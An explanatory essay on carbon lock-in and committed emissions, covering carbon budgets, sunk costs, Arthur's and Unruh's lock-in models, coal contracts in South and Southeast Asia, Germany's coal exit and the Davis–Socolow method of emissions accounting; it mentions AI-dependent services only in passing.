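# Carbon lock-in and committed emissions: how far existing infrastructure fixes the future, and what this implies for dependence on AI

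## Cumulative carbon, long-lived equipment and sunk costs

Carbon lock-in is the persistence of fossil-fuel systems. Power stations, furnaces, vehicles and pipelines stay in use because the technologies, the institutions around them and people's habits developed together and support one another. Committed emissions, which measure part of this lock-in, are the carbon dioxide (CO2) that analysts expect equipment to emit over its assumed lifetime at its assumed rate of use. A coal plant that opened this year has emitted very little so far, but if it runs for as long as such plants usually do, it will still be emitting in the 2060s.

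Both ideas concern how far past decisions determine the future. A similar question now arises about AI-dependent infrastructure, meaning services that would stop or seriously degrade if they lost access to the AI systems they use. Whether the carbon case is relevant to these services depends on its details, starting with how CO2 behaves.

### Why warming follows total emissions

Soot and sulphur fall out of the air within days or weeks, so the harm they do depends mainly on how much people are emitting at the time, whereas CO2 accumulates. Over the decade to 2025, the ocean took up 27% of human emissions and the land 22%, according to Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual accounts. About 48% stayed in the atmosphere (Katz-Rosene 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). The remaining few per cent are a mismatch between the estimates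 of sources and sinks. Much of the CO2 left in the air remains there for centuries, and some of it for many thousands of years.

This alone would not make temperature follow the running total so closely. Two pairs of opposing effects, each roughly cancelling, explain the rest. If all CO2 emissions stopped tomorrow, the ocean and land would go on absorbing CO2, which would cool the planet. But the deep ocean would take up less and less heat as it caught up with the warming above, and this would warm the surface. In climate models the two effects nearly balance, so the temperature stays about where it was when emissions stopped. While emissions continue, each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the sinks also take up a smaller share of each tonne emitted, so more of it remains in the air.

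The warming caused by CO2 is about k × E, where E is all the CO2 emitted since the nineteenth century and k is roughly constant. The 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put k at 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes), with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The Global Carbon Project projects world emissions of 43.3 Gt for 2026, which would add about 0.02 °C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) found that human-induced warming is rising by 0.27 °C a decade. CO2 emissions at their present rate account for roughly 0.2 °C of that. Most of the rest comes from methane and other gases, and from the decline of air pollution that used to reflect sunlight.

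The year in which a tonne is emitted therefore hardly affects the eventual warming. A plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year for 40 years does the same damage as one that emits 8 million a year for 20, although the second plant's annual emissions are twice as high. For the same reason, closing the first plant five years early, which avoids 20 million tonnes, does more to limit warming than cutting its yearly emissions by a tenth for its whole life, which avoids 16 million.

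### The carbon budget

Because the line is nearly straight, it can also be read backwards, from a temperature to a quantity of CO2. The carbon budget is the total CO2 that the world can still emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given level of warming, so a budget figure means little unless both are stated.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026) puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels at 150 Gt of CO2, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The budget runs from the start of 2027, according to the Japanese daily Shimbun Akahata in *「１．５度目標」守るには* (2026). The previous edition gave 170 Gt from the start of 2026. Subtracting 2026's emissions from that would leave only about 127 Gt, so the new edition must also have raised the estimate by some 23 Gt.

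Revisions of this size are normal. University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* gives the climate indicators team's estimate of the remaining carbon budget as 130 Gt from the start of 2026. The team's estimate was the same a year earlier, although the world emitted about 42 Gt in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* attributes this to a reassessment which found that human-induced warming had risen less than expected, largely offsetting the year's emissions. After subtracting 2026 emissions, the team's estimate leaves about 87 Gt, compared with the Global Carbon Project's 150 Gt.

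The gap arises because the planet is already close to 1.5 °C of warming. Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C. Dividing by the IPCC's value of k gives around 290 Gt, and the published budgets are lower largely because they also allow for warming from methane and other influences. With so little warming left, a 0.03 °C difference in estimates of current warming matters, because it changes the budget by more than 60 Gt. The required chance of staying within the limit matters just as much. The figures of 130 and 150 Gt are central estimates, which give about an even chance. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker lists just 30 Gt from the start of 2026, and the world has used that up within the year.

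Budgets for higher limits are larger and, in relative terms, steadier. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives the previous edition's values, counted from the start of 2026, for an even chance of staying within each limit: 170 Gt for 1.5 °C, 525 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,055 Gt for 2 °C. At 2026's rate of emission, these would last about 4, 12 and 24 years. Because warming rises in a roughly straight line with cumulative emissions, each extra tenth of a degree adds about 177 Gt to the budget, both from 1.5 to 1.7 °C and from 1.7 to 2 °C.

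The 1.5 °C budget is now more of a benchmark than a plan, because the UN Environment Programme considers a temporary breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The budget also covers only CO2, and the research in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) indicates that even with net-zero CO2 targets, holding peak warming well below 2 °C also requires stringent cuts in methane.

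### How slowly equipment turns over

Much energy equipment lasts longer than 12 or even 24 years. Cars typically last about 15 years and household boilers 15 to 20. Gas-fired power plants commonly run for 30 to 40 years and coal-fired ones for 40 to 50. Buildings often last a century. These lifetimes reflect when owners have tended to scrap things, and individual cases vary a good deal.

As a rough rule, if a stock keeps a constant size and its ages are evenly spread, owners replace about 1/L of it each year, where L is the typical life in years. That is about 7% a year for cars, which last about 15 years, 2.5% for power plants with a 40-year life, and little more than 1% for buildings that stand for 80 years. If every car sold from January 2027 were electric, then by this rule half of today's petrol cars would still be in use in the middle of 2034, and the last would go at the end of 2041.

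Short-lived equipment is also installed in longer-lived structures. A house may go through four or five boilers, but each new one has to suit the same walls, radiators and gas connection. A boiler's lifespan therefore understates how long the house is likely to keep burning gas.

### Sunk costs

When owners keep old equipment after something better appears, it is often because replacing it would waste money. A sunk cost is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by closing or selling the asset.

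Suppose a workshop buys a gas furnace for $10,000. The furnace will last ten years and burn $1,000 of gas a year, so ten years of heat will cost $20,000. The next day, a dealer offers an electric furnace that would supply the same heat for $15,000, including purchase and electricity. The owner would have bought it if she had known about it earlier. Now, keeping the gas furnace will cost her another $10,000 for fuel, while switching will cost $14,000 after she sells the gas furnace second-hand for $1,000. She keeps the gas furnace, which is the right decision on these figures.

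The sunk cost here is $9,000, the purchase price less the resale value, and it equals the installed gas furnace's advantage over a replacement. Before the purchase, an electric furnace had to cost less than $20,000 over ten years to be the cheaper choice, but afterwards it has to cost less than $11,000. The advantage lasts until the gas furnace wears out and the owner has to buy a new furnace of either kind.

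This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already put so much into it. The workshop owner reaches her decision to keep burning gas by disregarding the $9,000 altogether. The owner of a power plant can use the same reasoning, with revenues added, to decide when to close the plant.

### Increasing returns and Arthur's model

Sunk costs help keep existing equipment in use, but they do not explain why buyers so often choose the same technology again when that equipment wears out. The explanation is path dependence, a process in which early events shape which later outcomes are possible or cheap. Its usual source is increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply, mechanics learn to repair it, and filling stations or spare parts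 become easier to find.

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the standard model of lock-in in 1989, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for the same users, and nobody owns or promotes either. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once. Half have a private preference for A and half for B. An adopter's benefit from a technology is its private value to them plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of it.

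Suppose each person values the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 5, plus a bonus of 2 for each earlier adopter of that technology. The first two people prefer A and choose it. If the third prefers B, she compares 10 for B with 5 + 4 = 9 for A and chooses B, so either technology could still win. If the third had also preferred A, a fourth person who preferred B would compare 10 for B with 5 + 6 = 11 for A. She would choose A, and so would everyone after her.

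People who prefer B choose A instead once A's lead exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the bonus, which here is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. Until one side leads by three, each new arrival is equally likely to choose A or B. The first three arrivals have a one in four chance of deciding the contest, and on average it takes nine.

| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes all later adopters | Payment that would make B as good as A for someone who prefers B |
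|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | none needed |
| 1 | 2 in 3 | none needed |
| 2 | 5 in 6 | none needed |
| 3 | certain | 1 |
| 10 | certain | 15 |
| 100 | certain | 195 |

If the same people had arrived in a different order, B could have taken the whole market. Without the bonus, the order would not matter, because everyone would follow their own taste and the market would split about evenly. The payment needed to change course also grows with A's lead. When A has just reached a lead of three, a payment slightly above 1 is enough to bring a person who prefers B back to B. At a lead of 100, each such person would need more than 195.

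The better technology can also lose. Arthur considered adopters who all have the same tastes. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Everyone picks A, because it is worth more to each of them than B when they choose. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if people had chosen it instead.

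Economists dispute how much of this applies to real markets. The result holds only if the bonus can grow large enough. If all the bonuses together could never exceed 4, no lead would outweigh a preference worth 5, and both technologies would survive. The result also requires that neither technology has a sponsor. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that where a better technology exists, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch, for instance by subsidising the first users. They also doubted the best-known historical example, the QWERTY keyboard. Their objection is stronger for a product that one firm can own and promote than for an electricity grid, where many firms and public bodies must switch together. Gregory Unruh later applied increasing returns to these larger systems in his account of carbon lock-in.

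### Three senses of "irreversible"

People use "irreversible" in three different senses. Something may be physically impossible to undo, like the extinction of a species, or possible to undo at a cost, like the purchase of the gas furnace. It may also be practically irreversible, meaning that it could physically be undone but nobody able to undo it is likely to, because of cost, coordination or politics. A market with a lead of 100 for A is reversible at a cost if a government is ready to pay the 195 per adopter, but practically irreversible if no government is, even though the technology and prices are the same in both cases.

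Emitted CO2 is close to irreversible in the physical sense. Machines and minerals can remove it from the air, but Friedlingstein reports that these novel methods removed only 0.002 Gt in 2025, less than half an hour of the world's fossil emissions. New forests take up far more, about 2.2 Gt a year, but the Global Carbon Project finds that this offsets only around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. By the IPCC's value of k, lowering the temperature by 0.2 °C through CO2 removal alone would mean taking out some 440 Gt, which would take new forests two centuries at the present rate, assuming no deforestation.

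The same distinction applies to the dispute over 1.5 °C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which projects 2.7 °C by 2100 under current policies, warns of an "irrecoverable overshoot" unless governments cut emissions rapidly. Yet Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes how a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels and deep cuts in methane could limit peak warming to 1.7 °C and then bring it back below 1.5 °C. The two are compatible because governments could still follow this path, even if they probably won't.

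The operator of a plant that emits CO2 can shut it down within hours. This stops further emissions, though what the plant has already emitted stays in the cumulative total. The owner may lose money, the workers their jobs and the town its main taxpayer, and these losses may be large enough that nobody with the power to close the plant will do so. Its future emissions are therefore either reversible at a loss or practically irreversible, depending on who would bear the losses and who decides.

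## The techno-institutional complex: how fossil-fuel systems hold their place

Closing a coal plant would usually harm others besides its owner, because lenders, fuel suppliers, engineers, regulators and customers have also made plans around it. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that such groups and the equipment they depend on come to support one another, so that fossil fuels stay in use even where cleaner equipment is available and cheap. He called the result a techno-institutional complex, meaning a large technical system together with the firms, professions, rules and public bodies that sustain it.

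### The puzzle of cheap savings

Unruh began by observing that carbon-saving equipment spread slowly even where it seemed to save money. Engineers kept finding motors, lights and heating systems that would cut both fuel bills and emissions. In 1980 the UK Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy use per unit of economic output by 20%. After the country had made those savings, a 1990 study found ways to save another 20%.

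Economists who modelled the whole economy doubted such findings. If the equipment saved money, they reasoned, people would already have bought it, so it must have costs the engineers had overlooked, such as staff time or the risk of breakdown. Others pointed to barriers inside firms and households. A landlord, for example, has little reason to buy an efficient boiler when the tenant pays for the gas. Unruh accepted that these barriers exist, but each concerns a single decision. He thought larger causes lay in how industries and governments had grown up around fossil fuels.

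His paper combines research on innovation, business strategy and institutions into one account, using the car and the electricity grid as examples. It contains no formal model or new data.

### How the petrol car became a system

Around 1900, steam, electric and petrol cars competed to replace the horse. Fifteen years earlier the petrol engine had looked the least promising of the three, because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap, since refiners had it left over from making kerosene. Petrol cars also benefited from luck when towns closed the horse troughs where steam cars refilled with water, and when a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race persuaded the carmaker Olds to switch to petrol engines.

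The petrol car became the dominant design, the version of a product that becomes the market standard. Mass production then made it cheaper and better, which widened its lead through the increasing returns that Arthur modelled. By Unruh's account, 1,900 American firms were making petrol cars in the 1890s and only a few dozen in the 1920s, and by 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had 90% of the American market.

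The surviving firms specialised. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for one part, such as ignition or lubrication. Engineers in such a company become very good at improving their part, and few would gain from abandoning the engine. When a rival technology appears, established firms usually respond by refining the old product, which is one reason radical inventions tend to come from newcomers.

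Other industries came to depend on the car. Refineries, glassworks and rubber plants supplied the manufacturers, road builders needed asphalt and concrete, and service stations and motels opened along the roads. Shared standards, such as octane ratings for fuel, allowed these firms to invest separately and still make compatible products. The standards also made it harder to switch to a different technology. A company that wants to sell electric cars does not know whether anyone will build charging points, and a company that could build them does not know whether anyone will buy the cars, so each may hold back even though both would profit if they moved together.

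Finance also favoured established firms. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings, so most of the money was held by firms that were already successful, and they spent it on what they knew. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt, which are mostly established firms too. Newcomers had to turn to venture capital or government research programmes, on stricter or more expensive terms.

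Professions and associations then formed around the car. The YMCA, a Christian youth organisation, worked with automobile clubs to set up schools for mechanics. Universities opened departments of highway and automobile engineering, and students trained for the jobs that existed. Engineers founded the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1905, car workers formed a union in the 1930s, and drivers had their own clubs. Meanwhile, people chose their homes, jobs and holidays assuming they could drive.

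Cement makers, brick makers, rubber companies, road builders and motorists lobbied the government for new roads, and taxes on fuel and vehicles helped to pay for them. The new roads brought more driving, which raised more tax for further roads. During the Second World War the US government also invested over $30 billion in the car industry. It had no particular loyalty to any manufacturer, and sued General Motors under competition law while continuing to extend the road network and protect oil supplies.

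Parts of this complex support cars in general, not just petrol cars. An electric car can use the same roads, suburbs and motels, so a switch from petrol to electricity threatens refineries, filling stations, engine plants and fuel-tax revenue but leaves much of the complex intact. A switch from cars to trains would threaten nearly all of it. A complex therefore resists a replacement more strongly when the replacement can reuse less of it.

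Electricity followed a similar course. Thomas Edison's first system, which opened in New York in 1882, used direct current, which could travel less than 2 kilometres. It lost out to the alternating current used by his rival Westinghouse, which could travel much further and so let companies build large power stations close to their coal. Carley's *Historical analysis of U.S. electricity markets* describes how Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary and later owned several utilities, then campaigned for state regulation because it would let utilities operate as monopolies. Regulators went on to set prices high enough to cover a utility's costs and give it a reasonable return.

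This made new power stations an almost risk-free investment. Unruh describes the resulting loop, in which regulators approve a plant, the larger system supplies cheaper and more reliable power, customers buy more appliances, and regulators approve another plant to meet the demand. Regulators also have a personal reason to prefer familiar technology, since they could lose their jobs over a blackout.

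### Persistent, but not permanent

Unruh described lock-in as persistent rather than permanent. Gas lighting replaced whale oil and was later replaced by electric lighting, and freight moved from canals to railways and then to lorries. In his view, a techno-institutional complex can delay its replacement but not prevent it. The delay is still harmful, because CO2 emissions keep accumulating in the meantime.

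Unruh (2002) argued that a techno-institutional complex is unlikely to produce the conditions for its own replacement and that outside forces are probably necessary. In Carley's summary of his argument, governments can clean up the emissions and leave the rest of the system alone, change some of its components, or replace it. The more ambitious options may be unavailable until something weakens the lock-in, and Unruh thought the most likely cause was a crisis that focused public attention.

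Carley tested this against the history of American electricity since the late nineteenth century. She found that the industry was becoming less carbon-intensive and its generating plants smaller, because of much the same forces that had built the old system, namely competition between firms, government policy and customer behaviour. Escaping lock-in might therefore not require an extraordinary event, though she thought the escape was still incomplete. Her evidence is suggestive at best, since she relied on other historians' work and says that such a history cannot establish causes.

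### Infrastructure, institutions and habits

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a review that Unruh co-wrote, divides lock-in into three types: infrastructural and technological, institutional, and behavioural. The division is useful because the three types have different causes and respond to different policies.

Infrastructure can cause emissions for a long time without burning any fuel itself. Street layouts and the size of city blocks influence how far people travel and whether they can walk, and some street patterns have survived for hundreds or thousands of years. Replacing every bus and car in a city would not shorten the distances between its buildings. One study in the review estimated the emissions from future travel on existing roads between existing buildings, and found that they would be substantial even if transport became much cleaner. This may be the most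 durable form of lock-in and one of the least measured, since only a handful of researchers have attempted such estimates.

Institutional lock-in is often deliberate, whereas the petrol engine owed part of its lead to luck. People who write laws and found agencies usually want them to last, and those who benefit defend them. Seto and colleagues give the example of nuclear power. France invested heavily in it after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. In Britain, which faced the same embargoes, the share rose only from 12% to 19%. Domestic protests and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima seem to have had no effect on the French programme.

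The comparison qualifies Unruh's argument about shocks, since the same shock led to very different results in two neighbouring countries. It also shows that lock-in can favour low-carbon technology. Seto and colleagues treat lock-in as neutral in itself and reserve "carbon lock-in" for the harmful kind. Clean technologies can also lock out cleaner or cheaper ones. Silicon solar cells dominate their market, and when their review appeared, American federal agencies were spending far less on perovskite, a newer material that might make better cells, than on silicon.

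Commuting is the best-studied case of behavioural lock-in. People who drive to work every day stop weighing the alternatives, and information campaigns rarely change what they do. A review of 77 studies of attempts to change travel behaviour rated fewer than a fifth as methodologically strong, and only half of those, about seven studies, showed a reduction in car use. Habits seem to loosen when circumstances change. Drivers who received a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired. A study of 14,000 Brussels residents found that people who had recently moved applied for energy subsidies more often than those who had lived in their homes for over three years, although new occupants may simply have more reason to renovate.

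The three types also support each other. A spread-out suburb makes a car necessary, and people who need a car tend to oppose restrictions on driving. The United States introduced a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit during the oil crises to save fuel and repealed it in 1995.

### What lock-in adds to inertia and sunk costs

Old technology can survive for simpler reasons. One is inertia, since it would take years to make and install electric heating equipment even if everybody wanted it tomorrow. Another is sunk cost, which made the workshop owner keep her gas furnace. The old technology may also be better.

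Sunk cost and lock-in are easiest to tell apart when the equipment wears out. If sunk cost was all that kept the workshop owner on gas, she is now free to choose, and she will buy the electric furnace if it costs less over its life. But suppose every local fitter knows only gas, her grid connection is too weak, and the safety rules for her trade were written with gas furnaces in mind. She buys gas again. Lock-in, unlike sunk cost, explains why she does so when she has nothing left to lose on the old furnace.

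| Why the old technology stays | What its owner buys when it wears out | What would bring change sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | the new technology | faster manufacture and installation |
| Sunk cost | whichever costs less over its whole life | a replacement cheaper than the old equipment's running cost |
| Lock-in | the same again, because skills, networks and rules favour it | simultaneous changes by suppliers, customers and government |
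| It is better | the same again, even with equal support and all damage priced | improvements in the alternatives |

Railways show how the reasons combine. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path dependence* cites three conditions that the economist Paul David set out in the 1980s: parts of a system have to fit together, a shared technique brings increasing returns, and the investment is hard to reverse. Only the third concerns sunk cost. New railways have nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another. To stay compatible with its neighbours, a company replacing worn-out track also keeps the old gauge unless they change theirs too.

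It is harder to tell whether a technology dominates because of lock-in or because it is better. The petrol car may have won because it suited drivers better than steam and electric cars did, and the stories about horse troughs and races do not rule this out. Showing that lock-in did harm requires evidence that another path would have been better.

### The objection that harm needs proof

Arthur's critics centred their case on this demand. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early events influence the outcome but leave nobody worse off, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew, and changing it would now be expensive. The third degree, the only one that implies market failure, is an error that people could have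 avoided or could still correct. The inferior choice remains even though people can know that another option is better and have a workable way to reach it that would cost less than it gained.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY keyboard is inferior to its rival, Dvorak. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that there was no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior technologies, but added that less was known about other settings.

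By this standard, Unruh's history of the car does not prove much. Nobody has shown that steam or electric cars would have served drivers better in the 1920s, and buyers then could not have known about the warming to come, so their choice was at most second-degree path dependence. An argument that lock-in was harmful has to rest on what happened after the damage became known.

One reply is that emitters pay too little for the damage, or nothing at all. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts*, cite a mean expert estimate of $500 for the harm done by a tonne of CO2, far above any carbon price in force. Such estimates vary widely, but the argument holds with much smaller ones. In April 2023, less than 5% of global greenhouse gas emissions faced a carbon price at or above the $40 to $80 a tonne range that an international commission of economists had recommended.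 A typical coal plant emits about a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so even a $40 price would add about 4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

This also weakens the argument that somebody can usually profit by organising a switch to a better technology. Most of those who would gain from lower emissions live in other countries or are not yet born, so they cannot pool their money to pay for the switch. But unpriced damage is a different problem from lock-in. It could occur in a market with no increasing returns, where a carbon tax would be enough to correct it.

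The second reply concerns why the price is still missing. Unruh cites an estimate that governments were subsidising fossil fuels by $200 billion a year in the 1990s, when the risks of climate change were already well known. A few large companies with much to lose can organise more easily than billions of people who would each gain a little. If the industry's size gives it the influence to keep subsidies and prevent carbon taxes, the complex is protecting itself through politics, where Margolis and Liebowitz left open the possibility of lock-in.

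Together, the replies show that harmful lock-in of the third degree is possible and, for fossil fuels as a whole, likely, but they don't establish it in any particular case. A coal plant may still be running because of political protection or because the grid needs it on windless evenings.

### Measuring lock-in with scenarios

*Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson, 2015) was one of the first attempts to compare lock-in across technologies. It compares them on four dimensions: how long the equipment lasts, how much excess CO2 it would emit, how expensive it would be to replace early, and how strongly institutions support it. The data came mostly from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy scenarios.

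For the excess CO2, Erickson compared two IEA scenarios, one with high emissions and one that limits warming to 2 °C. If the world installs a coal plant between 2015 and 2030 in the first scenario but not in the second, the plant's lifetime emissions count as "over-committed". The cost of early replacement is the carbon price at which a new low-carbon alternative, including its construction, becomes as cheap as merely running the old equipment:

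carbon price = (full cost of the replacement − running cost of the old equipment) ÷ CO2 avoided

Suppose wind power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, while an existing coal plant produces power for $30 per megawatt-hour and emits one tonne of CO2 in doing so. Switching to wind breaks even at a carbon price of $30 a tonne. Now suppose an old car burns $1,000 of petrol and emits 2 tonnes a year, while a new electric car costs $3,500 a year including its purchase. Replacing the old car breaks even at $1,250 a tonne. Replacing a car early is expensive per tonne because the owner gives up a working machine to avoid little CO2.

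Coal plants accounted for 200 of the 270 Gt of over-committed CO2. They last 45 years on average, and it would take a carbon price of about $30 to replace them early. Gas plants came next, with 25 Gt and a price of $20. Petrol and diesel cars accounted for only 14 Gt, but the carbon price needed to replace them early was over $1,000. By this measure, it is far cheaper to buy a cleaner car in the first place than to scrap a more polluting one later.

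These three dimensions describe long lives and sunk costs. Only the fourth is meant to measure the techno-institutional complex, and it is the weakest. Erickson used market share as a proxy, reasoning that widely used technologies have more institutions behind them. Coal supplies 44% of the world's electricity in 2030 in the high-emission scenario and 23% in the 2 °C scenario, which gives a score of 44 ÷ 23 = 1.9. This score compares the assumptions of two scenarios and doesn't measure lobbying, standards, professional training or contracts. The figures for excess CO2 also depend on a baseline from 2014, and a baseline with less new coal would make them smaller.

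### Coal contracts in India, Indonesia and Pakistan

In much of Asia, utilities buy electricity from private coal plants under power purchase agreements. *Locked In and Priced Out* (Srivastav, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard terms in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, where agreements last 25 to 30 years. The utility pays a fixed monthly sum for the plant's capacity whether or not it takes any electricity, covers any increase in fuel costs, and guarantees the owner a return. The utility would also have to cover a carbon price, so the price would give the owner hardly any reason to burn less coal.

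In Pakistan, one coal plant sells electricity at 11.4 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while solar power costs 3.7 cents. Switching to solar might not save money, however, because the utility owes capacity payments even when a plant stands idle. These payments make up 70% of the average price of purchased power in Pakistan. If the same share applied to this plant, the utility would still owe about 8 of the 11.4 cents after switching. It would avoid the other 3.4 cents but pay 3.7 cents for solar, so continuing to burn coal would be slightly cheaper.

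Sunk costs explain some of this, but the contract's own effect is clearer in plants that rarely run. Pakistan pays for the full capacity of fossil-fuel plants that it uses less than 20% of the time. Srivastav and colleagues argue that such plants would have left the market without these payments. Capacity payments to private producers came to $4.5 billion in 2023, nine times the country's annual health budget.

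The need for reliable power cannot explain the size of Indonesia's surplus capacity. The main grid, which serves Java and Bali, has 60% more capacity than its highest demand, while the rules call for a reserve of 25%. Over the next 25 years, the country will pay an estimated $16.2 billion for idle coal capacity in that region. In India, coal power costs 4 to 6 cents and new renewable power about 2. Leaving old coal contracts there would save an estimated $7 billion a year, though the price comparison leaves out the cost of supplying power when there is no sun or wind.

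This evidence comes from case studies of three countries. Utilities seldom publish their contracts, and nobody knows how typical these countries are or how many years the contracts add to a plant's life. The share of the world's coal power under such contracts is also uncertain. Srivastav and colleagues put it at about 90% in one passage and more than half in another.

The best statistical evidence comes from India. *Contracts and constraints* (Khanna, 2025) used monthly records of coal plants from 2012 to 2020 and found that plants with more of their capacity under long-term contracts changed their output less when the price of coal changed. A carbon price acts on a plant in the same way as a rise in the price of coal, so it too would have less effect on these plants. The study measured how much electricity plants generate, which is only indirect evidence about when they close, and plants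 with long contracts may differ from the rest in other ways.

Contracts can also change which plants run first. Grid operators normally call on the cheapest plants first. However, *A multi-model framework for identifying affordable low-carbon electricity pathways for India* (2026) warns that if a contract misstates a coal plant's running cost, the plant may run ahead of cheaper ones. Agora Energiewende's *Reforming power purchase agreements for flexible coal power* (2026) lists fuel supply agreements and contracts between investors and states, along with agreements with utilities, among the causes of high coal use in South and Southeast Asia.

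Even so, some buyers have left their contracts. A private utility in Delhi asked to leave its agreement with a 25-year-old coal plant, arguing that solar power would be cheaper and cleaner, and India's electricity regulator agreed. Utilities in Rajasthan and Bihar then gave up contracts too. The plants may still sell power on the open market, where they have to compete. Pakistan stopped capacity payments to 18 producers and ended its contracts with five more, but the owners of Chinese-financed plants, who have some of the most generous terms, have refused to renegotiate.

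As grid electricity became more expensive in Pakistan, households and firms bought solar panels. Panel imports reached 14 gigawatts between 2022 and 2024, while consumption from the grid fell by 10%. But the capacity payments in the contracts that protect coal plants did not fall. Spreading them over fewer sales makes each unit from the grid more expensive, which gives the remaining customers more reason to leave.

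### Coal in Germany

In Germany, a new power system grew beside the old one. A 1990 law gave producers of renewable power subsidies and access to the grid, and by 1999 wind generation had increased 78-fold and solar generation 42-fold. Farmers, metalworkers and equipment makers now earned money from renewables and lobbied for them, much as the cement and rubber industries had once lobbied for roads. A stronger law followed in 2000, and renewable generation grew from 29 terawatt-hours in 1999 to 161 in 2014.

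In *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in*, a 2019 review of 21 papers on the German energy transition, Buschmann and Oels report that coal nevertheless kept its place. They attribute this partly to how politicians and companies argued about energy. Supporters of coal presented it as necessary for affordable and secure power, and the argument gained strength as nuclear power declined. In 2010 the government extended the permitted lives of nuclear plants by 8 to 14 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed course in four days. The shock removed a low-carbon competitor to coal instead of breaking carbon lock-in, as Unruh thought such a shock might, and coal took over nuclear power's role as the "bridge" to renewables.

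Buschmann and Oels selected papers that dealt with political argument, so their review cannot show whether argument mattered more than coal prices, mining jobs or the need for reserve capacity. They do make good use of the political scientist Kathleen Thelen's point that when circumstances change, somebody may have to keep defending an institution for it to survive. German coal had such defenders for decades, but in 2020 parliament passed a law requiring every coal plant to close by 2038, with compensation for some owners who closed early.

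## Committed emissions: the definition and the arithmetic

Germany's closure law will save only the CO2 that its coal plants would have emitted after their closing dates. To calculate that amount, analysts have to estimate how much each plant would have emitted, and for how long. The standard method comes from *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014). Davis and two colleagues had introduced the term "committed emissions" in 2010, with an estimate for a single year. The 2014 paper turned the idea into accounts that analysts can update every year.

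Ordinary emissions accounts record CO2 in the year it enters the air. Suppose a machine will run for five years and emit one tonne a year. An ordinary account lists one tonne in each year, but Davis and Socolow list all five tonnes in the year the machine starts. Those five tonnes are its committed emissions. After three years, three tonnes are realised emissions and the other two are the remaining commitment.

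The accounts need regular correction. If the owner scraps the machine after four years, the remaining commitment drops to zero and committed emissions fall from five tonnes to four. If the machine is still running in its sixth year, committed and realised emissions both grow by a tonne for each extra year.

### Four facts about each machine

The method requires the year a machine began operating, its expected lifetime, its annual emissions and, if it has been retired, the year of retirement. The dates are mostly on record. Most of the uncertainty comes from the lifetime, which nobody can observe in advance, and the annual emissions, for which good data are scarce.

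Davis and Socolow worked from a commercial database of about 95,500 fossil-fuel generators. It gave a starting year for 83% of them, and for most of the others they used the average for similar generators in the same country. Their emissions data covered only 2004 and 2009, so they assumed that a plant emits the same amount in every year of its life. They call this assumption arbitrary, and plants do tend to run less as they age. Their annual totals for past years agreed with the IEA's to within 9% from 1985 onwards, but only to within 42% before 1975. They assumed a lifetime of 40 years for every generator, a round number a little above the typical age of the retired generators in the database.

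### One power plant

For a single plant the calculation has two steps:

annual emissions = capacity × hours in a year × capacity factor × CO2 per unit of electricity

remaining commitment = annual emissions × (expected lifetime − age)

A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce running at full capacity all year. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a historical average of 53% for the world's power and industrial equipment. At that capacity factor, a 1-gigawatt coal plant would generate 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.53 = 4.64 million megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2, the plant would emit about 4.2 million tonnes (Mt) a year, or 167 Mt over 40 years. By the age of 12 it would have emitted 50 Mt, and it would emit another 117 Mt over the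 remaining 28 years.

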